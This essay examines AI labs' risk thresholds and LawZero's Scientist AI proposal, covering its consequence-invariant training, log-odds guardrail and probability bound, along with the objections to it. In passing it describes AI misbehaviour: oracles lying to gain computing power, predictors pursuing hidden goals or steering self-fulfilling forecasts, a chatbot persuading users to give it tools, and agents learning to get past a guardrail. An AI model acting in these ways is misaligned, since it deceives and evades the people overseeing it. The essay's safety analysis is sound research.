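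The thresholds for answers mostly concern how much a model helps a person, while those for autonomous action concern what it can do without one. In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the lower biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the higher one if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself once somebody connects it to the right equipment.

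Anthropic's 2025 policy also separated the two kinds of harm. One threshold applied to models that could help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. Another applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Only the second required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

The companies disagreed about how to handle persuasion, which causes harm entirely through answers. OpenAI removed it from its list of tracked risks in April 2025 and left it to be covered by other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Companies revise these documents often, so the details go out of date quickly.

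The distinction between helping a person and acting alone works poorly when the person approves everything. A manager who follows every plan contributes almost nothing, but an uplift test would still count the result as helping a human. The frameworks also focus on catastrophes, so they would not cover the patient who died on Saturday night. The hospital has to set its own objective for harms of that size.

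### Separating facts from reported claims

Bengio and colleagues make the most developed argument that a system would not cause a disaster even if it could, in their work on LawZero's predictor. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on a system's intelligence, goals and means of acting. LawZero wants to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goals and means of acting. The 2026 paper deals mainly with goals, and therefore with the claim that the system does not choose answers for their effects.

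The argument starts with a plan to relabel most of the training text as records of who said what, so that the predictor learns to explain people's words rather than imitate them. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements would appear as facts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would appear only as something the society said.

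Whenever the predictor explains why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to be useful in these explanations because one fact can explain many statements. For example, the fact that a chemical is poisonous can explain a doctor's report, a factory's warning sign and a widow's letter. Users could then ask whether something is true, as well as what people would say about it.

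This may work less well for subjects such as what nurses want, where almost all the evidence is things people said. The predictor would have to learn what a factual statement is from fields like mathematics and apply the idea elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that experiments should test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the assumption fails, the predictor would probably give uncertain answers, which is safer than being confidently wrong.

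### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating broad initial assumptions on a fixed body of evidence. Bengio said in the interview that earlier writers expected developers to reward oracles for accurate predictions about the future. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive by scoring the predictor only on how well it explains existing evidence.

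Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Roughly, exchanging two futures that looked equally likely beforehand should not affect the training. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist. They admit that auditors would struggle to confirm the property from a system's behavior.

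### The guardrail

Because the guardrail treats releasing an answer as a possible action, the scaffold first uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with the answer and without it. It compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't. If releasing the answer would increase the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it.

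Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and releasing an answer would raise the chance of a harm from 1% to 2%. The log-odds rise by about 0.70, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If another answer would raise the chance from 50% to 51%, the log-odds rise by only 0.04, and the guardrail lets it through. Both answers add one percentage point of risk, so this measure is much more lenient about harms that are already likely.

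Small increases can also accumulate. If 700 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and their effects add up, its chance rises from 1% to about 92%, although no single answer comes near the threshold. The manager who asks for one small step every morning could have this problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need the whole series of answers to stay within a limit, and suggest giving each deployment a risk budget.

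The guardrail improves safety only when withholding an answer is less risky than giving one. This is usually true when a hospital asks for a staffing plan, but when it asks whether a patient has sepsis, withholding the answer may do more harm.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training involves chance, since it normally starts from random settings, so one recipe could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above an agreed limit even with the guardrail in place. They prove that

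probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Both terms depend on grouping predictors into bands with similar training error. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors' settings are still random. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the theorem's limit is 100%, which is not useful.

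Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

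Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But without independence the number could be far larger. Suppose one predictor in a million has a mistaken concept of psychological harm, and this causes all 10,000 errors. *R*_shell would then be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic mistake of this kind would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other evidence the predictor has to account for.

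The argument for a small *C*_bad is that consequence-invariant training does not reward causing harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect and does not derive its size.

Nobody can calculate either term directly, and neither has been measured yet. Networks with random settings almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate a million accurate ones at random and count how many are dangerous. Testers could refute a proposed value of *R*_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The proof is short and follows from its assumptions, but the evidence that a real predictor would be safe consists of the arguments that both terms are small.

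### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

The theorem also defines danger relative to the evidence in the training data. If the data contain no sign that a certain drug is harmful, even an ideal predictor will miss the danger, and the drug can count as safe under the theorem. The argument also doesn't cover harm that a single bad answer could cause, such as a recipe for a virus or a mistaken staffing answer, because it relies on dangerous behavior requiring many coordinated errors. The hospital would still need separate evidence about uplift, human judgment and scaffolds.

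Bengio and colleagues reply to the objection that a forecast may change what it predicts. In their proposal, the scaffold uses written criteria to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, so the predictor never has to. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can release the one that would come closest.

This is a good reply to the worry that the predictor will acquire hidden goals, but the scaffold still chooses an outcome. Bengio's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is an election in which voters trust the AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it names. A scaffold that picks the forecast with the least predicted harm would then pick the winner. Publishing the criteria lets people object to them, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. For an election, the scaffold should probably refuse to answer.

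### Objections and the problem of competition

Dung and Mai assessed an earlier version of the proposal in 2025. They thought that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, perhaps almost inevitably. They also thought that, even without agency, people might misuse a superintelligent chatbot, or it might persuade them to give it tools. Bengio and colleagues would answer the objection about agency with their bound, since a predictor with hidden goals would have to make the coordinated errors that they argue are rare. Their argument excludes misuse, so that objection stands. Dung and Mai still found that the proposal was one of the two techniques with the fewest general weaknesses, out of the seven they compared.

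*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier version, objects that if an oracle were asked how to cure cancer, it might answer with a plan that includes building an agent. The predictor in the 2026 paper gives only probabilities, so it would not write such a plan itself. But the surrounding scaffold might, and the guardrail would have to detect the danger in one step of a long and useful document.

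The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, much as Tiehen argued about language models. One commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly, so human writing already contains many clues. The predictor could also learn from other people's experiments, just as readers of a published randomized trial can learn about causes without ever treating a patient. However, a system that can't run new experiments may learn more slowly than one that can.

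Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. Dung and Mai consider this the proposal's main weakness, because they expect such predictors to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Private companies would then have little reason to use them, although a publicly funded project might.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio replied that companies can add a guardrail to the agents they already sell, without replacing them. He does not expect training the predictor to cost much more than training current models, because it would use much the same data and kinds of neural network. He said it might even be more capable, because causal explanations tend to hold up better when circumstances change. He added that if customers want an agent, a scaffold can build one from the predictor's answers, including one that chooses informative experiments.

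The reply about guardrails is the most convincing because it requires the least change from companies. But Bengio acknowledges that an agent trained separately to get past an imperfect guardrail will eventually find a way. His solution is to train the two together, so that the agent avoids situations where the guardrail is uncertain. The published theorem does not cover this design, and LawZero is still working on a version of the guarantee that would cover agents.

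The claim about capability is still a prediction, since nobody has trained such a predictor at the scale of the leading models. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this claim compares better and worse versions of its own predictor and does not show that the predictor could match a commercial agent. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the design would be as solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

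Companies in a hurry could retrain an existing language model towards LawZero's objective, which is much cheaper than starting again. Bengio thinks this would probably make the model more honest and is worth trying. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, so it does not cover the version that companies are most likely to adopt first.
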